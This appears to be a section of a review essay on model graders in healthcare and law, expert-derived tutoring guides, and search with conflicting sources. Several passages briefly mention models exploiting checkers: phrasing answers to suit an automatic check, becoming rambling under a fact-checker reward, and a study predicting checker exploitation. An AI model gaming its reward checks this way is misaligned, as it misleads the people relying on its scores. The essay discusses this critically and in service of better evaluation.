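*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that model graders often had moderate to strong agreement with experts, though agreement varied widely between tasks. Buckley and colleagues found that on three of five tasks, the best of three leading models for each task agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other, but no single model did so on all three. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as physicians 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6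 using the same rubric. On decisions about how to manage a patient, the best model agreed with physicians 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time.

A small amount of expert work can improve a grader a lot. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points, and it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. Putting scored examples in the prompt didn't work reliably. The trained grader also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. But its scores reflect the grading habits of the physicians who trained it, so they will be generous where those physicians' scores were.

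In law, *LexRubric* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items. They would have agreed on about half the items by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, also lists near-zero or negative agreement on students' answers to a German criminal-law assignment when the grader had examples but no rubric. For Chinese legal tasks with about 12,500 expert-written rubric items, correlations with experts were 0.72 to 0.86. Detailed expert criteria may explain part of the difference between these two results, although the tasks and answers also differed.

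Errors are most worrying when they all go in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model graders with two clinicians on 50 answers to medical prompts, many of which lacked information needed for a safe reply. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Training on their scores could teach a model that it is fine to give a dose without asking about alcohol, and using several graders instead of one wouldn't correct their shared leniency.

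*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of model graders matched the main expert panel's scores better than a second human panel did. The second panel scored only 30 cases, so how much worse it did is uncertain. Still, human experts are an imperfect standard, and a model shouldn't have to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

### Explaining what experts do

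Models can take on expert tasks other than grading. If Polanyi was right that experts know more than they can tell, a model that studies what experts do might describe their methods better than they can. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring.

Earlier researchers interviewed four expert teachers and turned their accounts into a three-step guide for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to write its own guide. They then had GPT-4o respond to new mistakes using one guide or the other. On a 10-point scale, responses based on the model's guide scored 0.25 points higher. Novice human tutors who read the model's guide also scored about half a point higher than those who read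 the experts' guide.

These results don't fully support the paper's title. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the clear gains were in how caring they sounded. In both experiments, the difference in usefulness was too small to rule out chance. The model's guide included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' responses started with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Eight experienced tutors checked a sample of the scores. Their ratings correlated fairly strongly with GPT-4o's for caring (0.79) but only moderately for usefulness (0.54). The study didn't measure whether pupils learned more.

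The model also needed the experts. The guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations was no better than the interview-based one. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, did worse with its own guide than with the experts' guide, even when it had the conversations. Experts may therefore help more by letting a model observe their work than by explaining it, which would suit busy specialists.

### Looking things up

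A model that searches while answering can give facts it never stored and facts that changed after its training. Searching is much more dependable than the model's memory for a birthday that appears on a single obscure web page, and it lets a reader check the source. But access to good literature doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will express doubt. In the antibiotic-dosing test, OpenEvidence cited sources every time but acknowledged uncertainty only half the time.

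A model has to find the right text and then use it properly. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment is a useful test of the second step because every model received the same paragraphs. Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, though part of the gain may have come from learning to phrase answers the way the automatic check required. The model trained with pass-or-fail rewards was still badly overconfident, even though the researchers had removed necessary paragraphs from most of the questions. Only the calibration reward brought a model's confidence into line with how often it was right. A developer who adds search to a chatbot should therefore also train it on searches that fail.

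Searches often return sources that disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous. The paper points out that the usual way of checking claims hides these conflicts, because it counts a claim as supported if any document supports it. By that standard, answers of 2 g and 4 g to the paracetamol question could both count as supported.

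Their alternative compares each claim with each document separately. If D⁺ documents support a claim and D⁻ contradict it,

conflict = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

If three documents give a limit of 2 g and one gives 4 g, the claim "the limit is 2 g" would score 0.25. An answer that includes both figures counts as supported by all four documents and scores 0, so the measure rewards a model for reporting disagreement between documents.

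Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three models 100 questions and documents that disagreed. For each model, just over half the claims in its answers were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Asking for balanced answers barely helped. With the strongest instruction, the share of such claims fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. Some of the questions were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, so the results may not carry over to medicine. Showing a model the conflicts the program had found made its answers on TruthfulQA more truthful, which suggests that detailed feedback works better than a general request for balance.

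Search can't supply information that only the patient has. A chatbot can find every published paper on paracetamol and cirrhosis, but those papers won't show how much a particular patient drinks.

### What is left for experts

All these substitutes need someone to decide what deserves a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the same fact-checker to train both a helpful model and a rambling one, depending on what else they rewarded. In medicine, someone has to decide that asking about alcohol deserves more reward than giving three extra correct facts about the liver. Physicians can still make that decision well, even though they could no longer improve the best models' answers on HealthBench.

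Auditing the checkers also requires experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing model graders with physicians on each criterion separately. It cites a study of five graders in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, a weakness that an average score could hide. Finding such faults before training takes fewer resources. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict how a model would exploit a checker by auditing the checker and doing a short trial run.

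Answer keys need auditing too. When Liu, Halfaker and colleagues examined 50 cases where their program disagreed with the key, the key was wrong in 28, because its answers were outdated or annotators had made mistakes. Training a model on this key would have penalised correct judgements.

Experts are hardest to replace on disputed questions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to exam questions. The examiners and models all agreed where the grading rules were explicit. When the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the grader's judgement, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. Choosing the model that agrees best with the examiners wouldn't help, because this also favours the majority reading. Unless an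 expert records that both readings are defensible, training on those grades wouldn't teach a model to mention the minority reading.
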